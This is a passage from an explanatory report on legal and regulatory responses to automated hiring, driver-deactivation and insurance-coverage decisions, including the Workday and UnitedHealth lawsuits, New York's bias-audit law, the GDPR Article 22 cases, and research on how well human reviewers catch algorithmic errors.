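The applicants also had setbacks. In January Lin said the evidence suggested that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and she questioned whether they could represent a class. Around the beginning of June, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company need not hand it over. Although Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, the applicants cannot use the results to challenge that claim. There is a case for the privilege, since a company that had to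 disclose everything it told its lawyers might avoid looking for problems. But it keeps the tests from the people with the best reason to doubt them, which is close to Sharkey's complaint about in-house testing. The applicants can try to calculate different groups' success rates from Workday's records, at their own expense.

On 22 June Lin let the repaired California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the applicants now alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, which was a sufficient connection to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin rejected this because the California Supreme Court had held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct.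 The applicants therefore avoid the problem that defeated the aiding and abetting claim in 2024.

In the same order, Lin allowed one applicant, Jill Hughes, to argue that hiring software can screen out people who have been ill by relying on signs such as medical leave. Lin struck out a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because both went beyond the changes she had permitted. She did not decide whether either argument was sound.

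In September the applicants asked Lin to certify a class. Unlike the collective, a class can include people who have not signed up. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the applicants argued individual lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* says the motion proposes subclasses for race, gender, age and disability and names three products: Candidate Skills Match, HiredScore Spotlight and Fetch. The applicants say these tools rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic for every employer.

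Workday opposed the motion on 10 November (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). By then more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, and Workday asked Lin to undo the collective as well. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday argued that there is no common evidence that it made hiring decisions for its customers, and that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match. Lin is due to hear arguments about the class in March 2027.

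The software's flexibility supports Workday's claim that employers are in control. It also helps Workday by making the applicants' experiences harder to treat as one question. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant will have to pay for experts to examine a complex program to explain a few rejections. Keeping the group together would still require her to find a fair way to handle employers that used the same tools very differently.

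### A case with a short chain

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination laws, had a much easier case against iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had submitted the same application twice with different dates of birth and received an interview only for the one that gave the younger age. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle.

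Here the alleged discrimination came from a rule that the deployer itself had set. The software did what Lin's spreadsheet does, so nobody needed to ask how a model had learned to treat older people or whether the developer was anyone's agent. The applicant could also test the rule by changing one entry. Mobley could change his graduation year and reapply, but a different result might come from the other applicants, the employer's settings or a change in the model since his first attempt.

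### Federal policy since 2025

The EEOC accused iTutorGroup of deliberately excluding people by age, while Mobley's surviving claims allege adverse impact, which requires no proof of intent. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using adverse impact in enforcing civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley that cited its own guidance on adverse impact in hiring software, but that guidance has since been deleted.

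An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves, and the Workday case has continued. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. This is consistent with the iTutorGroup case if a fixed age limit does not count as AI. The order may therefore have stopped few imminent lawsuits.

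Its effect on evidence could be greater. The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone goes to court, whereas a private applicant must make a plausible case before demanding them. Experts told Boursorama that few applicants have sued over these tools, possibly because many do not know that employers use them. Mobley had reason to be suspicious after more than 100 rejections and an email in the middle of the night, but Ruth had only one letter saying that she did not match the profile.

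## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, requires employers to tell applicants about some of the software that Ruth and Mobley could only guess at. Employers must also publish figures on how it treats each sex and ethnic group. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the world's first to mandate published bias audits of commercial software.

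### What an employer has to do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool" that an employer uses to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Before the employer uses the tool, an independent auditor must calculate how often it favours each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit is valid for a year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.

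A candidate can do little with this notice. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), employers must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but they need not provide one, so a candidate who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions a right to "opt out" of the software, a right the city's rule does not grant.

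Only employers and employment agencies have these duties, and only for jobs connected to the city. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that developers need not audit their own products, though they may commission audits for their customers to use. Mobley's lawsuit, by contrast, pursues only the developer. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate the employers within it but not developers based elsewhere. However, the employer and its auditor usually lack direct access to the model and its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors must have no financial interest in the employer or the developer, but they don't need the city's approval to practise.

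### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

The definition of a covered tool has a technical part and an organisational part. The technical part requires that the software make a prediction or classification, and that a computer helped choose the inputs and how much each one counts. A fixed rule that a person wrote, like the age limits iTutorGroup allegedly used, seems to fall outside the law.

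The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule lists three ways this can happen: the employer relies on the software's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

If Ruth had applied for a job in New York, she could argue that the company relied on the ranking alone, since nobody opened her application. The head of personnel could reply that the ranking only set the reading order and that the recruiter's opinion of each CV counted for more. Ruth could not check this, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit, depending on how much each relied on the ranking.

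The exemption gives employers a reason to rely less on software, but they can also qualify for it by describing their procedures differently. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a group advances divided by the rate for the group that advances most often. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and a program advances 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The rates are 30 per cent and 20 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

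One of the city's worked examples is a program that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. That rule is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.33 and still comply with it.

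If a program scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss disparities at the cut-off an employer uses. Ruth's recruiter read the top 40 of 600 applications. Suppose 300 men and 300 women had applied, and half of each group had scored above the median. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.00, even if 32 of the top 40 were men.

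### What the ratio misses

An impact ratio doesn't show whether a program is valid, meaning that its scores predict job performance. A program that chose applicants at random would tend to have ratios near 1.00 if it assessed enough people. The audits the law requires also don't cover age or disability, so they would not have tested the age claim on which Mobley's collective is based.

The ratios are also unreliable for small groups. If 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women advance, the ratio is again 0.67, but chance could easily explain the difference. In another of the city's examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, giving a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, but must still publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids drawing attention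 to unreliable figures, but groups that are small at every employer may never be properly checked.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 published audits and found that 83 per cent were missing the race or sex of at least some applicants. They calculated how far the missing data could change each ratio. In the example with 200 men and 200 women, suppose another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 out of 250, or 16 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 advanced instead, the women's rate would be 36 per cent, higher than the men's.

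Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are extreme. Across the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and ethnic groups as the others.

The data in an employer's published audit may come from other employers. Several employers can pool their records, and one that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' records. An auditor with too few real records can use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found auditing practices that included generating applicants' scores at random, which reveals nothing about how the program treats real people.

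### Looking for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

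These low numbers don't prove the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might have sent its notices by email. It might also be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

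The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for warehouses or supermarkets. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But a real candidate would have had the same difficulty finding an audit before applying.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers with poor results may have kept them private, and auditors interviewed for a related study said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This share is higher partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, so many audits will include a low one even if low ratios are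 rare.

Publishing a low ratio can be riskier for an employer than breaking the law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a continuing violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost the employer much more, and applicants could use the published audit as evidence.

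### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waits for complaints before it acts. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called its system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

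The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they had used. City officials had not followed their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 violations are unproven, but the difference in findings suggests that the department checked the audits only superficially.

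All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not find employers that should have published one but had not. Candidates are unlikely to report these employers because they may not know that software screened them.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to search for violations beyond those complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It said it had limited resources and there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department had not looked for violations among companies that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these bias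 audits, nevertheless expect more structured enforcement.

The department has since gained money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement in general under the commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. More staff could help the department check published audits better, but to find missing audits it would have to look beyond complaints.

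### What a published audit adds to the chain

If an audit finds a low impact ratio, the employer doesn't have to stop using the program or explain the result. The department enforces the duties to audit, publish and notify, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 may therefore satisfy the department, but failing to publish a summary breaks the law even if the ratios are perfect. In Bovens's terms, the employer has to inform, but nobody has to question it about the figures or decide whether they are acceptable.

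The figures can still help someone with the power to ask those questions. Unlike Ruth, a woman who sees that her group's ratio is 0.67 has a reason to consult a lawyer. The court refused Workday's applicants figures of this kind. A published audit would be weaker evidence if it relied on other employers' data, but an employer that has published a low ratio can hardly claim it had no warning.

Audits may also change what employers do before anyone complains. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. One company told them it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That may reduce the risk from software, but it doesn't show that the people who replaced it choose more fairly.

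Requiring every ratio to reach 0.8 would give the audits consequences, but it would also penalise employers for chance results in small groups and encourage others to claim an exemption. Illinois instead forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Its law took effect in January 2026, but someone still has to detect the discriminatory effect.

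The city could also require an employer to investigate any low ratio and publish its explanation, without automatically banning the program. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit before they use a tool, a more modest check than the trials Sharkey proposed. They also recommend that each report name who reviewed the results and whom to contact. A candidate who found a ratio of 0.67 could then ask that contact what the employer had done about it.

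## Drivers dismissed by software and the right to human review

New York's audits compare groups of applicants, so they do little for someone who thinks software has made a mistake about him alone. European Union law sometimes entitles him to have a person review the decision. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam over what the reviewer has to do.

### How Uber closed its drivers' accounts

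Uber's risk team uses software to look for signs of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the main case, describes a program with dozens of rules and internal protocols that staff had to follow once it flagged a driver. Uber said that employees in Krakow then investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

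Uber told four drivers by message that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. Nobody from Uber had spoken to any of the four, and all lost their income from the app.

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, explicitly consented to or authorised by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person put their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Losing an account is clearly significant for a driver, so the dispute was about whether the decisions were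 "solely" automated.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the Krakow team's work took the decisions outside Article 22, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains that a company must ensure human involvement is meaningful, and that Uber had not shown that its staff's work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversations to decide what to do. A record of how many flags the staff had rejected, and why, might have helped Uber's defence.

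Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about automated decisions, and the court ordered Uber to give the drivers the data behind its decision so that they could check it. Uber and Ola had argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets. TaxiPoint reports that the court considered the secrecy out of proportion to the harm of an unexplained dismissal, although a company has some reason to keep its fraud rules from people who might evade them. Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. By then the case concerned two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal.

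The Ola case shows that a decision can be significant without ending anyone's work. Ola gave drivers a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, and used both in allocating rides. The District Court ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) believed this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. On appeal, Ola also had to explain how it used the scores and profiles. Without these explanations, a driver with a high fraud score might notice only that he was getting worse trips.

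### A fine for suspensions that nobody reviewed

The Krakow staff looked at the drivers' cases, but in August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other decisions that, in its view, involved no human. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French privacy regulator CNIL, lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has yet given a final ruling.

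Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (the story also ran in Formosa Deportiva as *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost work.

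An automatic suspension can be reasonable if a passenger may be in danger and no reviewer is available. The examples in the Reuters story are less urgent. Uber's systems suspended drivers on suspicion of taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A few hours' delay for a human check would have cost Uber little, whereas the driver lost income immediately.

Drivers are now extending the argument to pay. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"* reports that they began a class action in Amsterdam on 2 September 2026. WIE International, the foundation representing them, contends that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set the payment for each trip and choose the driver. If the court agrees, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions and offer human review to drivers who object,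 because it could hardly have people set millions of fares.

### When a score is already a decision

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate a score and another act on it. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

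The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have got an explanation from either organisation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation for a decision it had not made. At the bank in her case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court didn't say how often a bank would have to depart from the scores before it no longer counted as drawing strongly on them.

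Ruth's program ran inside the supermarket company. If a separate firm had calculated the scores and sent them over, and a low score nearly always meant rejection, she would have a good argument under SCHUFA that the firm had made an automated decision about her. Judge Lin reached a comparable result against Workday under American agency law, though her test is whether an employer delegated part of its hiring, while the European test is how heavily the employer relied on the score.

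In February 2025 the Court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. Under the ruling, the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed list of every step is not.

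For Ruth, such an explanation might be that she would have scored 67 if each of her two short jobs had lasted a year. She could then say why she had left them. The ruling does not require a company to explain why it designed the program as it did.

If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The right to an explanation applies at least to decisions that fall under Article 22. Metikoš (2023), commenting on the Amsterdam rulings, notes that scholars have long debated whether the right also covers decisions in which software plays a smaller part.

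### What each law asks of the human

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company may now let software alone make a significant decision, though stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

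The British rule usefully directs reviewers to disputed cases, where the person affected can supply new information, but it depends on people asking for a review. Ruth might be the only one of the 592 applicants the supermarket rejected to write back, in which case a program that was wrong about 50 carers would be challenged only once.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through apps, whether or not they are employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person for the worker to discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. It must also have enough staff to oversee its systems, give them the training and authority to override an automated decision, and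 protect them from dismissal for doing so. The suspensions in the Dutch regulator's case would be unlawful under the directive even if they lasted only a day.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Until a national law puts it into effect, a directive generally binds governments but not private companies, so a driver in Berlin still has to rely mainly on the GDPR. Employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

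California approved its own rule on 30 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that the governor had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on software when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on software, a human must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews.

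| Law | When a person must act | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Before a significant decision, unless an exception lets software decide alone; after it, if someone contests a decision based on a contract or consent | Consider the case with real power to change the outcome |
| UK Act of 2025 | After a significant automated decision, if someone asks | Intervene, and consider what the person says |
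| Platform Work Directive | Before an account is restricted, suspended or closed, and again if the worker requests a review | Make the decision, then answer the request with reasons |
| California's SB 947 | Before discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on software | Corroborate the software's output |

In California, if the human reviewer concludes that the software's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the dismissed employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result, and must name someone to contact. If the other side in a lawsuit over the duty to review shows that software was used, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the software.

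The word "corroborate" is weak, because a manager can satisfy the text by checking the output against the same data that produced it. The law does not require her to speak to the employee, or to have any training or a minimum amount of time. It also does not define "primarily", so an employer might avoid the duty by describing a score as one factor among several, much as New York's employers can under the audit law. The penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can also award damages.

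The California law may not help many drivers, because its duties apply to disciplining and dismissing employees, and most of the state's app-based drivers are independent contractors under a 2020 ballot measure. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed an earlier draft in June that also covered "deactivation". The final law mentions deactivation only in the clause on the burden of proof.

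### Evidence that reviewers miss mistakes

All four laws rest on the assumption that a person who reviews a decision can tell whether it is wrong. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. Such policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. They may also shift blame from the agency and the developer to the person at the screen, which would write Elish's moral crumple zone into law.

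Part of Green's evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which members of the public predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss their court dates. Participants who saw a program's risk score predicted less accurately than the program did alone. They could not judge their own accuracy or the program's, and they responded to the scores in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Professionals can also use their discretion unequally. After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

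*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, explains why even conscientious reviewers fail. They use "the control problem" to mean people's tendency to become complacent or too deferential when they supervise a system that is usually reliable. They draw on decades of research into pilots and industrial plant operators. People are poor at watching for rare faults, lose skills they no longer practise, and come to trust a machine that has nearly always been right. Training and warnings do not remove the problem, which affects experts as well as beginners.

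This means improving a program can make human supervision of it worse. Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using such tools for high-stakes decisions, with some exceptions, unless the tools are much better than people at the task. They would rather divide the work, giving software the parts it does best and people parts where they have to think for themselves.

Recent hiring experiments support doubts that human review corrects biased software. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, participants also favoured it, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*,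 tested 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory program's advice as readily as advice from a program designed to be fair.

These reviewers had a particularly hard task because a preference for one race can show up only across many decisions, and no single recommendation need look wrong. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may therefore be poorly placed to detect discrimination, and New York's impact ratios are better suited to revealing it.

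Green's conclusion is also broader than the evidence supports, since people do sometimes catch errors. In the 2025 simulation, the intensive-care doctors caught most of the unsafe doses. Green's remedy leaves room for such cases. It would require an agency to show, before adopting a system, that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public review.

### When a reviewer adds something

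Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 50 of them are innocent. A careful reviewer clears 30 of the innocent drivers but also mistakenly clears 19 of the 950 who cheated. Whether her review does more good than harm depends on how much worse it is to dismiss an innocent driver than to keep a dishonest one. If it is three times as bad, she has prevented 90 units of harm and caused 19.

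More generally, let e be the share of flags that are wrong, H the share of wrong flags that the reviewer overturns and F the share of correct flags that she overturns. B is the harm of acting on a wrong flag, C the harm of ignoring a correct one and K the cost of reviewing a case. Review is worthwhile if

e × H × B > (1 − e) × F × C + K

Human review is generally useful only if the reviewer can tell wrong flags from right ones. If the reviewer overturns nothing, the company pays for a review that changes no decisions. A reviewer who overturns a tenth of the cases at random clears 5 innocent drivers and 95 dishonest ones, which prevents 15 units of harm and causes 95. A reviewer who clears innocent and dishonest drivers at the same rate can help only if the flags are so unreliable that the company would do better to ignore them all.

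The formula also shows why good software is hard to supervise. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, the same careful reviewer clears 6 innocent drivers and about 20 dishonest ones, so the harm she prevents (18) no longer exceeds the harm she causes. The doctors in the simulation stopped 83 per cent of unsafe doses but also 29 per cent of safe ones. If one dose in a hundred had been unsafe, instead of one in three, the same behaviour would have been worthwhile only if following unsafe advice did at least about 35 times as much harm as stopping safe advice. The difference in harm may well be that large for a dangerous overdose, but is unlikely to be for a suspected detour.

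To raise H without raising F, a reviewer usually needs information that the software did not have. A driver accused of taking a detour may know that the police had closed the road. The Krakow staff, who did not speak to the drivers, could check whether the data matched the fraud rule but had little chance of learning that a driver whose data matched had not committed fraud. The British right to make representations is stronger on this point than California's duty to corroborate.

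The reviewer also needs to form her own opinion before the software's output influences it, for example by reading the trip records before she sees the score. This takes time, and a reviewer with 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. Health insurers face similar complaints about doctors who approve claim denials too quickly.

Reviewers need authority because H stays at zero if they can spot a mistake but not reverse it. H also stays at zero if a reviewer fears that her manager will count every reversal against her, which is why the Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who override a system.

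The company has to measure whether its human review works. It can put some cases with known answers into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are, then count how many wrong flags they catch and how many correct ones they reject. This is a better test than the share of flags that reviewers overturn, because a low share may mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking. If Uber had kept results from such a test for its Krakow team, the Court of Appeal could have examined them as well as Uber's assurance that two people had agreed.

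## The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's predictions of nursing-home stays

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022 and went into a nursing home for rehabilitation. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days and then stopped. According to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, his family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died. His estate leads a proposed class action, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients and families suing blame the denials on a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that physicians made every denial.

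The lawsuit, like the Uber drivers' case, is about whether people really made the decisions that a company attributes to them. But American law gives these patients no equivalent of Article 22, so they have to rely on what UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents.

### How a forecast could become a denial

Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The insurer decides before or during a nursing-home stay whether the stay is medically necessary. If the insurer decides it is not, the patient has to leave, or pay and hope to recover the money later. Since July 2019 a company called naviHealth has done these reviews for UnitedHealth, which bought it in 2020.

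nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that it estimates how much function the patient will regain, how likely a return to hospital is and where similar patients went afterwards.

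Even an accurate forecast of a patient's stay can be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose half of the past patients who resembled Lokken stayed for more than 17 days. Seventeen days is then a fair estimate for him, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 would cut short about half the stays of people like him. The records may also be misleading because they show how long people stayed, which depends partly on when earlier insurers stopped paying, rather than how long they needed to stay.

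HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to a whole caseload, an employee with 100 patients and an average forecast of 17 days could exceed the forecasts by 17 days in total. One patient who needed three extra weeks would use up more than that, and the employee would have to end other stays early to make up the difference. In this account, employees have a strong personal reason to treat the forecast as a limit, even though no program denies anyone care.

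Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises the patients' complaint. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow its predictions.

### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says that about 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, review continuing stays and can approve more days but cannot deny them. According to the company, coordinators who can't tell whether a stay is still necessary refer it to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth also says that the physicians do not rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators have not used it for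 any part of prior authorisation, the approval of care in advance, since May 2023.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is "used as a guide" to what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That use could benefit patients, because a coordinator who expects someone to go home in ten days can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time.

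There is also a good reason for someone to review these stays. Medicare covers a stay only if the patient needs skilled care every day and can in practice get it only in a nursing home. A home that earns money from a longer stay has a financial interest in finding that the patient qualifies. Congress also created Medicare Advantage partly because it expected private insurers to control costs.

Tunheim wrote in 2025 that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict. He may have been summarizing a narrower denial, because in its 2026 memorandum the company explained how coordinators use the program and denied only that anyone uses it to refuse care.

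### Deciding whom to review

The same memorandum says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. It adds that they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. The forecast can still affect who loses cover, even if no physician sees the forecast.

Suppose two patients both need 40 days of care, but the program forecasts 14 days for one and 35 for the other. A coordinator reviews each patient on the forecast date and every week after that, so the first patient has four reviews before day 40 and the second has one. If each review carries a 10 per cent risk of a mistaken denial, the first patient has about a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of losing cover too early, compared with 10 per cent for the second. This difference would remain even if the physicians were equally careful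 with both patients.

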